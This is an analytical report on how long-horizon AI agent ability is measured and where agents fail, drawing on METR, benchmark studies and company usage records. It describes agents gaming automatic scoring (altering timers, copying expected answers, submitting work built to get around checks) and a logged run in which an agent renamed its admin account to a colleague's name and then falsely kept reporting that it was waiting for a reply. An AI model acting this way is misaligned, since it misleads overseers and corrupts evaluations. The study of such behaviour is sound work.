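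He also points out that the graph does not show what caused the improvement. He suspects much of it comes from tools, checks and harnesses. METR tests a model together with a harness, so its results measure the two combined. This matters for predicting what larger models will do, but much less for knowing what the complete system can do now.

### Whose time?

The human times depend on who does the tasks. METR's contractors come to each task without knowing the code or the project, much like a new employee or a freelancer, so METR thinks its times are probably longer than those of a professional doing similar work in a familiar setting. An eight-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that an agent can do what an experienced employee does in a day. Naam says the gap between a generally skilled programmer and an expert in the field could be as much as tenfold.

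METR also averages only the successful attempts, which causes an error in the opposite direction. If two of four people finish a task in three hours and the other two give up after six, the recorded time is three hours, although a typical professional would need longer.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, measured how much such problems matter. METR's analysis treats each human time as exactly known, even if it comes from very few attempts or from an estimate. ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty through to the final results, using published code that was almost entirely AI-written:

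- Including the uncertainty in human times made the confidence intervals 14% wider.
- Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.
- A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.
- The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

The third result means that a measured horizon of 16 hours could correspond to a true one of about 7 hours or about 37. This uncertainty, a factor of 2.3 in either direction, equals 1.2 doublings, or only about five months of progress at the pace of Time Horizon 1.1. The doubling time is less uncertain because an error that makes every task look twice as long also doubles every horizon, which leaves the growth from one model to the next unchanged.

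The trend would be less steady if the error depended on task difficulty. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that more capable people had worked on the harder tasks. They would have finished sooner than a typical professional, making those tasks look shorter than they are, and METR's chart would then understate how quickly horizons have grown. Checking this requires data on who attempted which task, which ErnestScribbler has asked METR to provide.

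### Tidy tasks and judgement

METR's tasks have clear goals and a program that scores the result. Lee points out that in real workplaces, a task often depends on other tasks and other people, the goal may change during the work, and people may disagree about whether the result is good.

METR largely accepts this. It says its tasks are much cleaner than real work, and it found in the original paper that agents did worse on messier tasks. In later research, agents did substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. The sports club's program would pass automatic scoring because it passed its tests, but it would fail a review of the whole work because it broke the treasurer's spreadsheet.

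In response to the criticism that its graph covers only software, METR says that horizons in other fields also grew exponentially, though from different levels. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. At a doubling time of four months, a field in which agents' horizon is a hundred times shorter than in software would be a little over two years behind, assuming progress there is just as fast. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, the three measures that show faster progress are concentrated in programming and mathematics. AI companies have deliberately trained models for both, and programs can easily check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose results are harder to check.

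Records from AI companies also suggest that horizons are shorter on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October agents succeeded at 46% of the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Naam concludes from such records that METR's graph badly overstates what agents can do in practice.

The November update tested judgement more directly. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored them. No program can check whether an evaluation is good, but METR's staff can judge because they design evaluations themselves. According to Newsroom America, the researchers considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

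This result is striking for models that can write large programs, but a count of useful designs treats one that needed one more revision the same as one that missed the point. The result also means more if METR's staff would usually find evaluations designed by human researchers useful, since most first proposals in research lead nowhere.

The comparison is clearer on the second task, scoring philosophical arguments, where people did better than models. Recognising a good argument is a narrower skill than producing one, and an agent on a long project needs it constantly, for example to decide which of two plausible explanations to pursue. The skill also matters when training uses a language model as the judge, because if the judge is worse than a person at telling good arguments from bad ones, training will pass on some of its mistakes.

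Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, welcomed the move towards more creative tests. He was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, and said that fully understanding this will take much more work.

Two tasks can't establish a general rule about judgement, and neither gives a time horizon on its own. Fitting a logistic curve requires marking every attempt as a pass or a fail, so for open-ended work someone has to decide what counts as a pass. Two reasonable researchers might decide differently and get different horizons from the same results. Automatic scoring avoids this problem by restricting the test to tasks where what counts as a pass is not in dispute.

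### When the agent cheats

Automatic scoring also gives an agent a way to pass without doing the task. An agent asked to make a program faster might change the clock that measures the program's speed, or find the expected answers in a file and copy them. Researchers call this reward hacking.

After every evaluation, METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks by staff to flag suspicious runs. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide whether to change the score. The runs could in theory finish in about a day, but an evaluation typically takes one or two weeks, partly because of this review.

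Finding the cheating still leaves the question of how to count it. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts at tasks that take a person 16 hours. It succeeds honestly in 35, fails honestly in 35 and cheats in 30. With the same slope as in the worked example, the three ways of counting give these results:

| Treatment of the cheating runs | Success on 16-hour tasks | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 35% | about 8 hours |
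| Leave them out | 50% | 16 hours |
| Count them as successes | 65% | about 33 hours |

The agent behaved in exactly the same way in all three cases, but the highest horizon is more than four times the lowest.

Each way of counting measures something different. Treating the runs as failures shows how often the agent currently completes tasks without cheating. But it may underestimate the agent's ability, since an agent that takes a shortcut on a task might have completed it properly if the shortcut had been closed. Leaving the runs out may make the agent look better than it is, because if agents cheat most on tasks they can't otherwise do, this method mainly removes failures. Counting the runs as successes is hard to defend as a measure of useful work, but it shows how long the time horizon would appear to someone who trusted the scoring program.

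Closing the loopholes is better than choosing between these figures, and METR has repaired or removed tasks that made cheating easy. But on longer tasks, an agent has more opportunities to find a shortcut, and reviewers must read a longer record to tell whether it used one.

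## Where agents fail in long tests and simulations

A time horizon measures the length of task an agent can complete, but researchers can learn little from a pass or a fail about what went wrong. To find out, they lengthen tasks until agents fail, read the records of failed runs, or leave an agent to work on one problem for days.

### Lengthening tasks that agents can already do

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* took short tasks and made them longer. For websites and operating-system commands, it used tasks that GPT-5-mini had completed in a trial run. It either inserted steps that the agent couldn't skip, such as checking a file's permissions before changing it, or joined several tasks into one. It did the same with database queries and with a simulation of two robot arms that move coloured cubes.

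GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded in 36.3% of 3,132 attempts. Their success rate was 24.1% on websites and between about 37% and 42% in the other three settings.

With the robot arms, success fell much faster than the simple model of accumulating errors predicts. GPT-5-mini succeeded on 92.6% of the shortest tasks. If each level added one more task of the same kind and errors were independent, it would have succeeded on about 74% at the fourth level. Instead, its success rate fell to 40.7% at the second level, 25.9% at the third and 7.4% at the fourth. Claude Sonnet 4's success rate fell from 96.3% to 3.7%.

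The set-up probably explains part of this. The model wrote the whole sequence of arm movements in advance, and the simulator then carried it out. If a cube slipped, the model never saw it and couldn't correct the plan. An agent in a normal loop could have, so the robot results mostly show how badly models plan without feedback.

The paper also concludes that stronger models alone are unlikely to solve the problem, partly because the gap between the two models narrowed on the longest tasks. But both success rates were near zero on those tasks, so the gap would have been small in any case. Neither model was among the strongest of 2026, so the experiment can't show whether a better one would have collapsed at the same point.

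### Seven kinds of failure

The researchers sorted the failed runs into seven categories. The examples are theirs.

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Environment | A command fails for lack of permission, and the agent carries on as if it had worked |
| Instruction | The agent puts a block in the matching bowl when the request was for a mismatching one |
| False assumption | The agent takes it for granted that every database table records a creation date |
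| Planning error | The agent starts stacking blocks before it has cleared the space |
| History error accumulation | An early table wrongly includes deleted records, and every later calculation uses it |
| Memory limitation | Figures the agent read earlier no longer fit in its context window |
| Catastrophic forgetting | The rule "never touch the payments schema" is still in the context, but the agent proposes a change there |

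The last two differ in whether the information is still in the model's context. In the sports club example, the summary had left out the restriction, so the failure was a memory limitation.

Planning errors were the most common failure for both models, accounting for 64.9% of GPT-5-mini's failures and 46.5% of Claude's. Memory limitations accounted for 18.3% of GPT-5-mini's failures but only 2.2% of Claude's. Claude more often misjudged the environment (32.5%) or the instruction (16.5%). Planning errors made up 94.9% of failures with the robot arms but only 36.7% with operating-system commands.

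Catastrophic forgetting accounts for at most 2.5% of GPT-5-mini's failures and 4.4% of Claude's, so the paper's figures don't support its claim that forgetting is a dominant cause of failure. These upper bounds are the combined share for memory limitation, forgetting and false assumptions (20.8% for GPT-5-mini and 6.6% for Claude) minus the share for memory limitation.

A language model sorted the failures into categories. On a sample of 40 failed runs, its agreement with a person was 0.84, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement between two people was lower, at 0.61. The categories evidently have blurry boundaries, so small differences in their shares mean little.

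In one sample trajectory, an agent must report the total of a cancelled order from an online shop. At step 4 it has the list of orders open but goes to the video games section without reading the list. At step 10 it does the same. At step 32 it reads the total, $365.42, writes that it will report the figure after visiting the video games section, and leaves. The run ends at the 60-step limit without an answer. The researchers say they built such samples from known patterns of failure, so this one is best read as an explanation of history error accumulation.

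### Where the error enters

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* uses a released log of a failed run in a simulated software company as a running example. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository, copy the code and start a server. It was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to a different colleague and, for the remaining 81 turns, reported that it was still waiting for a reply. When the run ended after 22 minutes, the agent had copied no code and had not restored the account's name.

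The study traced each of its 95 failed runs back to the earliest error that led to the failure, because a label such as "stalled" describes how a run ended but not what caused it. In 42% of the failed runs, that error was a wrong decision by an agent that had adequate information. In 26%, an agent made something up. For example, one agent gave a mapping service a placeholder instead of the access key. In another 11%, an agent misread or ignored something it had seen.

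In 13 runs the fault was there from the start, mostly because a managing agent had given its team a garbled or altered version of the task, so the team worked on the wrong question. The same weakness appears when a subagent's brief omits a restriction.

People had marked the decisive mistake in 88 of these runs. In 37 of them, the study placed the original error earlier than they had, usually because the plan or list of facts contained the wrong assumption before an agent acted on it.

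Both studies found that bad plans and decisions cause more failures than anything else, but they seem to disagree about how errors spread. In the Mirage study, history error accumulation accounts for 0.1% of failures with operating-system commands and none elsewhere. In the Dependable Agents study, agents kept and reused faulty information in 74 of 95 runs. Much of the difference probably comes from how the studies counted. The Mirage paper labels its sample trajectories by the nearest cause at the turning point, so a wrong plan that an agent followed for 40 steps would count as a planning error. The Dependable Agents study recorded the origin of an error and its spread separately.

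Neither study provides much evidence about runs of many hours. Runs in the two main groups of the Dependable Agents study had median lengths of only 33 and 9 steps. In nearly all runs, the agents changed nothing outside their own system, so the study can't show how often an agent's error does damage that others have to repair.

Some runs ended for reasons outside the agents' control. In 26 of 58 runs of one system, the model provider's content filter blocked a request and crashed the run. In 25 of those 26, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The people who labelled the runs blamed the wrong agent in 21 of those 25. These counts come from a search of the raw logs, so they don't depend on a language model's judgement.

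### Which remedies would have reached it

For each run, the Dependable Agents study also asked which remedies could have detected the error and acted on it:

- An independent judge that reads the evidence the agent ignored: 74% of runs
- A fixed statement of the task and its limits, written at the start: 67%
- Checking beliefs against the environment before acting on them: 43%
- A rule that stops a run when it stalls: 40%
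- A recorded source for every stored fact: 38%
- Ordinary tests: 21%

Restoring the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough to recover from it in 35 of the 95 runs. In another 56, the fault was in the plan, the brief or the rule for stopping, so the restored agent would probably have repeated the error. In the Alex Turner case, restoring the agent's memory also would not have corrected the wrong name on the account.

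These percentages are judgements based on records of past runs, because nobody reran the agents with the remedies in place. The gains from LongHorizon-Harness somewhat support the first two remedies, since it uses both. Going back to an earlier point helped in MAGE, but MAGE also passes on a note about what went wrong, so the agent doesn't start again with the same beliefs.

### Exploring with partial information

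In the tests so far, the agent is given its goal at the start. In *UltraHorizon*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues placed agents in three environments with hidden rules to discover by experiment. An agent has to form a guess, design a test of it, remember the result and drop the guess if the result contradicts it. Standard runs take more than 60 tool calls and 35,000 tokens on average, and runs in the heaviest setting take more than 400 calls and 200,000 tokens.

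People scored much higher than agents built on the leading models of the time, and scaling up alone didn't close the gap. Luo and colleagues identified eight types of error and traced them to two causes: a lack of basic abilities that the task requires, and what they call "in-context locking". The term suggests that an agent stays tied to ideas from earlier in its own record. That would fit the Dependable Agents study, where agents usually responded to a detected problem by changing the next action but keeping the belief behind it.

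Results like these can become outdated quickly. On ARC-AGI-3, which places AI systems in unfamiliar, game-like environments without instructions, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.5%. Its successor, Opus 5, scored 30.2% in July 2026, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. ARC-AGI-3 is a different test from UltraHorizon, but both depend on working out rules by trial and error, so the gap UltraHorizon found may be smaller for newer models.

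### Building whole programs

*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) contains 20 tasks that experts would need an estimated 40 to 400 hours to complete. They include building a spreadsheet program, writing a compiler for the C language and rewriting Kubernetes, a large system for managing servers, in another programming language. Agents had between 2 and 10 hours. The average attempt processed 27.2 million tokens and the longest 877 million, but the models wrote about 0.5% of the total. Most of the rest were instructions and earlier output that the harness sent to the model again at every step.

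The researchers tested 13 combinations of model and harness, with five attempts at each task, or 1,300 attempts in all. The models included Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. No combination succeeded in more than 30% of its attempts. A program generally had to satisfy every hidden check to pass, so an agent could build most of a working spreadsheet and still fail.

Desai and colleagues analysed 526 failures from half of the tasks:

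| Main reason for failure | Share |
|---|---|
| The submitted code didn't work | 41.6% |
| The agent ran out of time | 31.4% |
| The agent tried to cheat | 15.4% |
| The agent stopped too early | 7.6% |
| The agent checked its work poorly | 4.0% |

The last row understates how common weak checking was, because 524 of the 526 failures showed some form of it. The share of failures from running out of time may partly reflect the rules of the test, since agents didn't know their time limit and so couldn't decide which parts to finish first.

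Agents also got stuck repeating themselves, and one made the same tool call 877 times in a row. In Claude Code, attempts with the least repetition passed 41.9% of the time, compared with 3.2% for those with the most. In Terminus 2, a simple open-source harness, 32% of tool calls exactly repeated an earlier one. Terminus 2 also accounted for 63 of the 83 timeouts examined. Repetition is easy to count while an agent is running, so a harness could use it as a warning sign without any information about the task.

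None of the 71 scored Terminus 2 attempts that used compaction passed, compared with 8.9% of those that didn't. This doesn't show that compaction caused the failures, because an agent already struggling produces a longer record, which makes compaction more likely.

Agents submitted work designed to get around the checks in 10.2% of attempts. The rate was 26% for GPT-5.5 and 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.7. The defences caught every case the researchers identified, but cheating that left no trace would not appear in these figures.

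### Building on their own code

SWE-Marathon ends when the program is finished, but most software has to change afterwards. An agent that chose an awkward structure for the first version then has to work with it. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) tests this with 69 tasks, each a series of large requests that the agent has to carry out on code it wrote itself, with several hours for each request.

SlopCodeBench measures how code deteriorates as a program grows. It divides 36 problems into 196 checkpoints and records whether the code works and how bloated and wordy it becomes. On the leaderboard published by Snorkel AI, an AI training data company, GPT-6 Astra has the best result on the strictest measure, passing 16.3% of checkpoints. The same run passed 69.4% on the most lenient measure. Even a very recent model therefore rarely meets every requirement in this test, though it gets much of the required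 behaviour right.

### Months of simulated business

Many businesses depend on decisions whose results take months to appear. Vending-Bench, which Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson introduced in 2025, simulates such a period by having an agent run a virtual vending-machine business. The individual decisions are simple, but a run can exceed 20 million tokens, according to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. The benchmark therefore tests whether an agent stays consistent more than whether it can solve hard problems.

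Every model in the original study had some runs that went off course. The agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders they had placed or repeated the same actions in a loop. A small error like a misread schedule can affect everything that follows. If an agent believes a delivery has arrived when it hasn't, it may try to fill the machine with stock it doesn't have, see no sales and draw the wrong conclusion about its prices.

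An average balance can be misleading because some runs collapse. Suppose an agent manages a simulated business in ten separate year-long runs, and ends nine with $5,000 and one with nothing. The average is $4,500, an amount none of the runs produced. An owner with one business would care more about the one-in-ten chance of losing everything than about the average.

A simulation also leaves out much of what makes a real year difficult. A real supplier may go bankrupt, change its terms or remember being treated badly. A real colleague would probably have noticed an agent taking their name, but nobody objected when this happened in the simulated software company.

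The agent's circumstances also stay the same in a simulation. Over a real year, the model provider would probably replace the model, websites would change their forms, passwords would expire, and the owner might change their mind about what to sell. Good results over a simulated year are therefore evidence that an agent can keep its records and decisions consistent over a long run, but much weaker evidence that it could run a real shop for a year.

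### Does more running time keep paying?

Tests give little reason to expect that an agent that fails after five hours would succeed if given fifty. When Desai and colleagues ranked attempts at the same task by the number of tokens they used, the lowest fifth passed 11.3% of the time and the highest fifth 8.3%. The extra work may not have caused the lower pass rate, since agents that are stuck also keep using tokens.

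Even the leading model on Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, Gemini 4 Carbon, passed only 45.9% of its 122 long professional tasks, which come from 55 sub-industries. Kimi 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 both passed 43.4%, but the listed running time was about 61 hours for Kimi and 177 for Opus. On SlopCodeBench, GPT-6 Astra cost nearly three times as much per checkpoint at extra-high effort as at medium, but its strict score rose only from 14.8% to 16.3%. It did write less bloated code at the higher setting, which could matter later.

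METR (2026) studied the question more directly in July with a measure called the expenditure horizon. Agents tend to make cheap progress early and then slow down, while people improve more steadily. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which people's improvement catches up with an agent's, so the agent is the better choice only for smaller budgets.

The test case was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, contributors have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR interviewed two of them and had a language model estimate the work behind each record. METR concluded that people need roughly 16 hours for each further 1% improvement, or about $2,500 of labor at $150 an hour.

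Six models then worked alone for up to five days each, starting from a version that trained in about 86 seconds. Each could spend up to $10,000 on model calls and computing. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had horizons of $0, because their apparent gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 did best, cutting training time by about 1.5%, or 1.3 seconds. At METR's estimated rate, people would have cut it by about 4% for $10,000.

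METR also calculated the horizons of the two best models with cheaper and more expensive human work. These figures show how the agents' gains grew with spending, because at the horizon the agent has achieved exactly what people would have achieved for the same money:

agent's gain = expenditure horizon / human cost of a 1% improvement

| Human cost of 1% | Opus 4.8: horizon | Opus 4.8: gain | GPT-5.5: horizon | GPT-5.5: gain |
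|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | 0.12% | $160 | 0.16% |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.32% | $2,300 | 0.92% |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.44% | $9,400 | 0.94% |

Opus 4.8 gained 1.32% from the first $3,300 and only about 0.1 percentage points more from the next $11,100. GPT-5.5 gained almost nothing after $2,300. The Opus total of $14,400 is above METR's $10,000 limit for a run, so it may be partly an extrapolation, but the gains clearly level off even without it.

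METR explains this by comparing the agent to an apple picker who can reach only the lower branches. Once those are bare, neither more time nor a second picker of the same height helps. The run records fit this explanation. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants of its solution, most of which changed the values of the same few settings. The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the best two models' ideas and praised GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data, but described the changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs". The agents also tried shortcuts, such as ending the training the first time a measurement reached the target.

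The comparison seems unfair to the agents in one respect. Their budgets included computing for experiments, which made up 70% to 90% of the cost, while METR left computing out of the human estimate because contributors had spent little on it. A more economical harness would have reached the same results for less money, but the horizon would hardly change. Opus 4.8 improved the program by about 1.5%, which people could do for about $3,750, so its horizon couldn't rise above that figure unless it found further improvements.

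This also explains how agents can be cheap and still stop making progress. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that leading models complete tasks at their 50% time horizon for roughly 3% of what a person would cost. That estimate covers tasks short enough for the models to complete often. The speedrun, by contrast, always has another improvement to find, and the agents ran out of ideas long before they had spent their budget.

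METR's result comes from one run per model on one problem. The models started from a version to which other agents had already contributed, which probably left fewer easy gains. The Decoder points out that METR didn't test the newer models Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5. METR also didn't test people working with agents. A person who suggested a new direction whenever the agent stalled might get much more from the same budget, although METR notes that people with AI help have sometimes done worse than people alone.

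## Long projects and everyday use at software and AI companies

METR's speedrun tested agents working alone, but software and AI companies mostly use them alongside people. These companies publish case reports, each about one large project, and records of how often agents complete the ordinary tasks that employees give them. Some of the large projects lasted a week or more, but in the usage records agents fail at many jobs that would take a person an afternoon.

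### A browser, a compiler and a port

In January 2026, Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, set hundreds of agents to build a web browser. They wrote more than a million lines of code in close to a week. In earlier attempts, agents of equal status had kept each other waiting for shared files and avoided the difficult parts. Cursor then gave them different roles. Planners looked through the code and created tasks, workers completed the tasks, and a judge decided at the end of each cycle whether to continue. The agents used models from OpenAI, which quotes Cursor's team as calling the models "much better at extended autonomous work".

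Programmers who downloaded the code found that the published version did not compile. Automated checks on many recent changes had failed. After repairs, the browser could display simple pages, but with visible faults. Critics also pointed out that it relied on existing open-source components, although Cursor had described building a browser from scratch.

Nicholas Carlini, the Anthropic researcher who found the 23-year-old kernel flaw, reported a similar project in February. Sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions for a processor. They produced about 100,000 lines of code in two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and the model calls cost just under $20,000. The compiler could build a working Linux kernel for three processor families.

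Carlini let each agent choose its next task and claim it by writing a small file, so that the others would not take it. He put most of his own effort into the tests, which included existing test suites for compilers. Work on the kernel was harder to divide, because all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's work. Carlini therefore compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and only the remaining files with the new one. If the kernel then failed, the fault probably lay in the remaining files, so different agents could look for different bugs.

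The compiler still needed GCC for part of the kernel's start-up code on ordinary PCs, and the programs it produced ran slower than those GCC produced with all optimisation switched off. Carlini reported these limits himself, and added that new features and fixes had begun to break things that already worked. One of the first complaints from outside was that, on some systems, the compiler failed on "Hello world", the program that beginners write first, unless the user specified where to find certain standard files.

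Agents ported Bun, a program owned by Anthropic that runs JavaScript outside a browser, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The job covered 535,496 lines and took 11 days, with one engineer supervising. Reading every line would have meant getting through about 100 lines a minute for eight hours a day, so supervision on this scale has to rely mainly on tests. Most of Bun's test suite is written in JavaScript and TypeScript and checks what Bun does, so the same tests work whichever language Bun itself is written in.

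### Checking a copy against the original

A port can also be compared with the original working program. OpenAI and academic partners made such comparisons in several of the eight research-software projects described in The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software*. In one, agents rebuilt STAR, a program of more than 20,000 lines that finds where short pieces of genetic material belong in a genome. The team ran the old and new versions on 10,000 pieces from yeast cells. The two versions gave the same result in 99.815% or 99.883% of cases, depending on the type of data, and neither placed a piece that the other failed to place.

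Another project combined 15 quality-control tools into one program and cut the running time on a large dataset from more than 15 hours to about 15 minutes. But The Decoder reports that the agents couldn't reliably judge whether their work was scientifically correct, which shifted much of the researchers' work from writing code to checking results.

In the comparison with STAR, for example, a difference in one piece out of several hundred may be harmless, or it may always affect the same gene. The test can find the difference, but someone who knows what biologists use the program for has to decide whether it matters. A perfect copy will also reproduce any mistakes in the original program.

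These projects are therefore long by the amount of code, but the agents get an answer to most of their questions within minutes.

### Failed attempts are rarely published

Companies choose which projects to describe. Suppose twenty companies each try one ambitious project, and each has a 10% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 88%. If only the successes become public, readers see an impressive program but don't learn about the eighteen or so failed attempts. A case report can prove that a result is possible, but it is weak evidence of how often another team would get it.

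The same problem affects research papers written by AI. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that a developer can cheaply submit many such papers to conferences, announce the acceptances and keep quiet about the rest. Acceptance also depends heavily on luck. When the AI conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. The AI Scientist-v2 project did report its failures. Of the system's three papers that entered review for a workshop in 2025, one scored above the acceptance threshold.

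The choice of project is also a source of selection bias. A company that wants to show that an AI agent can work autonomously for a long time has good reason to choose a compiler, for which decades of tests already exist, over a project whose quality would be open to dispute.

### Two research questions with no test to pass

Kirgis and colleagues tried the opposite kind of project. They gave agents the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet published, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. Those researchers, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded what the agents wrote. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model for tables has changed in character.

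Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in the OpenClaw harness. Each agent had $3,000 for model calls, separate computing credits, a virtual machine and access to the open web. The deadline was five days, and the researchers extended it by one. They stepped in twice more, to repair a fault in the harness and to ask for a more readable version of the papers.

The agents handled the engineering well. They surveyed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired their own computing environments, including four rented machines that kept crashing because a system folder was missing. Before the experiment, nine of the researchers' eleven collaborators had predicted that the agents would get caught in a loop of errors they couldn't resolve.

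On a scale from 1 to 6, the persona paper received a 2 (reject) and the paper on tables a 1 (strong reject). The agents had started with ideas close to those of the original authors, but within ten hours they had tested the most ambitious ones on small, hand-picked or artificial data and dropped them. The agent working on tables tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't help, and concluded that no such signal would, which the paper's reviewer called "a huge leap".

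The agents had time to do better. The one working on personas had planned to spend about 42 hours comparing three methods, but settled on one after five hours, when a quick first test gave a fairly positive result. The researchers had tried to prevent this with a rule that no agent could start writing in the first 48 hours, but a subagent could waive the rule if it judged the exploration sufficient. Each agent spent less than half of its budget for model calls.

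The agents also received plenty of criticism. They could send drafts to a subagent that saw only the finished paper, and to three outside reviewing tools. The subagent never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds, and its objections overlapped with those of the human experts. But it listed serious faults alongside trivial ones, and the agents treated them similarly. They usually responded by narrowing a claim or adding a caveat, and the subagent eventually criticized one paper for containing "a 40-line hedged block that argues with hypothetical reviewers".

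As in the failed runs of the Dependable Agents study, the agents had the evidence against their approach but didn't act on it. This suggests that giving an agent more reviews won't help much unless it can also tell which objection should make it start again. The results also don't prove that the reviews were good, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate.

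Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers had reasons to be harsh. They knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. But some of the faults aren't matters of taste. Both papers ran over the nine-page limit onto a tenth page, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review. The persona paper had no figures in its main text, compared with 15 in the original.

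The researchers repeated one of the experiments with a different model and harness, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, and nearly all the same failures appeared. They haven't yet published results for Claude Opus 5 or Fable 5. The result may not hold for newer models, since Opus 5 did much better than Opus 4.8 at working out unfamiliar games.

The researchers found no evidence that the agents had faked results. The agents began with more marketable claims and withdrew them when the data contradicted them. They had trouble deciding what to try next, as did METR's speedrun agents, which ran out of ideas.

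### How OpenAI counts successes

Usage records avoid some of the selection in case reports, because they include ordinary failures. OpenAI published figures for its own research staff in September and November 2026. In the September report, OpenAI describes roughly this procedure:

1. It collects sessions in which members of the research organisation used coding agents. This covers most but not all use, and the staff include managers and people who build infrastructure.
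2. It sorts the tasks by the estimated time a person would need.
3. A classifier, which is itself an agent, looks for evidence of whether the task succeeded.
4. OpenAI leaves out tasks whose outcome remains uncertain. On the chart of success over time, it also leaves out any point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 people.

The third and fourth steps could shift the result in either direction. Suppose that of 100 tasks, 40 clearly succeed, 40 clearly fail and 20 are uncertain. The published rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. Researchers may close a session without comment either because they got what they needed or because they gave up.

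The successes in the September figures may include tasks where people helped the agent. In the preceding six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. This doesn't measure how much they helped, since an intervention might be a short correction or a completely new approach.

The November figures, by contrast, are for tasks that agents completed on their own, and Naam notes in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that OpenAI had updated its method. The two reports are therefore not strictly comparable. In the November figures, success on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and success on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%.

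Success rates depended heavily on the kind of work. The table combines rates from OpenAI with two from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site ixbt.com.

| Task | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
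| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% |

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports a similar pattern in broader categories: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

With differences this large, a change in the mix of tasks can change the overall rate even if the agents stay the same. If a quarter of all tasks were monitoring and the rest were code for serving models, the overall rate would be 38.5%. If monitoring grew to half of the tasks, the rate would be 52%. OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed what they delegate, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) also reports. This could raise or lower the rate, since people learn which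 tasks to avoid but also try more ambitious ones as agents improve.

By October, researchers at OpenAI were each running an average of 5.7 "agent-workdays" a day, each equal to eight hours of continuous work by an agent. That comes to almost 46 hours of work in every 24, which is possible only because the agents run side by side. More than two-thirds of researchers had at least four running at once, and over 10% had at least 16. Because the figure adds up separate runs, it doesn't measure how long any one agent stayed on course. In mid-August, the figure was 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. When OpenAI published that figure in September, Jungco (2026) cautioned in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* against treating it as a measure of extra research.

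### Minutes in the office, hours on the benchmark

Naam bases his criticism of METR's graph on these records. He calculates that agents at OpenAI reach 80% success only on tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes. For Google, which published a similar chart for a single period when it released Gemini 4 Argon, he puts the figure at about nine minutes. Estimates based on METR's chart and Epoch AI's index of model capabilities are 33 times higher than the OpenAI figure and 41 times higher than the Google figure.

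A rough check supports the order of magnitude. If OpenAI's two groups of tasks typically take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the midpoints of their ranges on a logarithmic scale, then the logistic curve that METR uses passes through both October rates with a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. The exact match with Naam's figure is partly luck, because he allowed for faulty requests and this calculation doesn't. The calculation also extends the curve to tasks much shorter than those it is based on.

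The same calculation for March gives about 51 minutes at 50% and 13 minutes at 80%. In seven months, the 50% horizon grew about 2.6-fold, while the 80% horizon grew by only about 30%. Naam also finds that progress at 80% has been slow. On this reading, agents can now do many more long tasks but are almost as unreliable on short ones as before.

**Unclear requests** are another possible explanation. Some requests are ambiguous, rest on a false assumption or need a tool that is broken. If a fixed share of requests is impossible for these reasons, the success rate falls at every task length, and the 80% horizon shrinks most. The table repeats the calculation for different shares.

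| Impossible requests | 50% horizon, March | 50% horizon, October | 80% horizon, March | 80% horizon, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |
| 10% | 1.0 hour | 3.0 hours | 15 minutes | 26 minutes |
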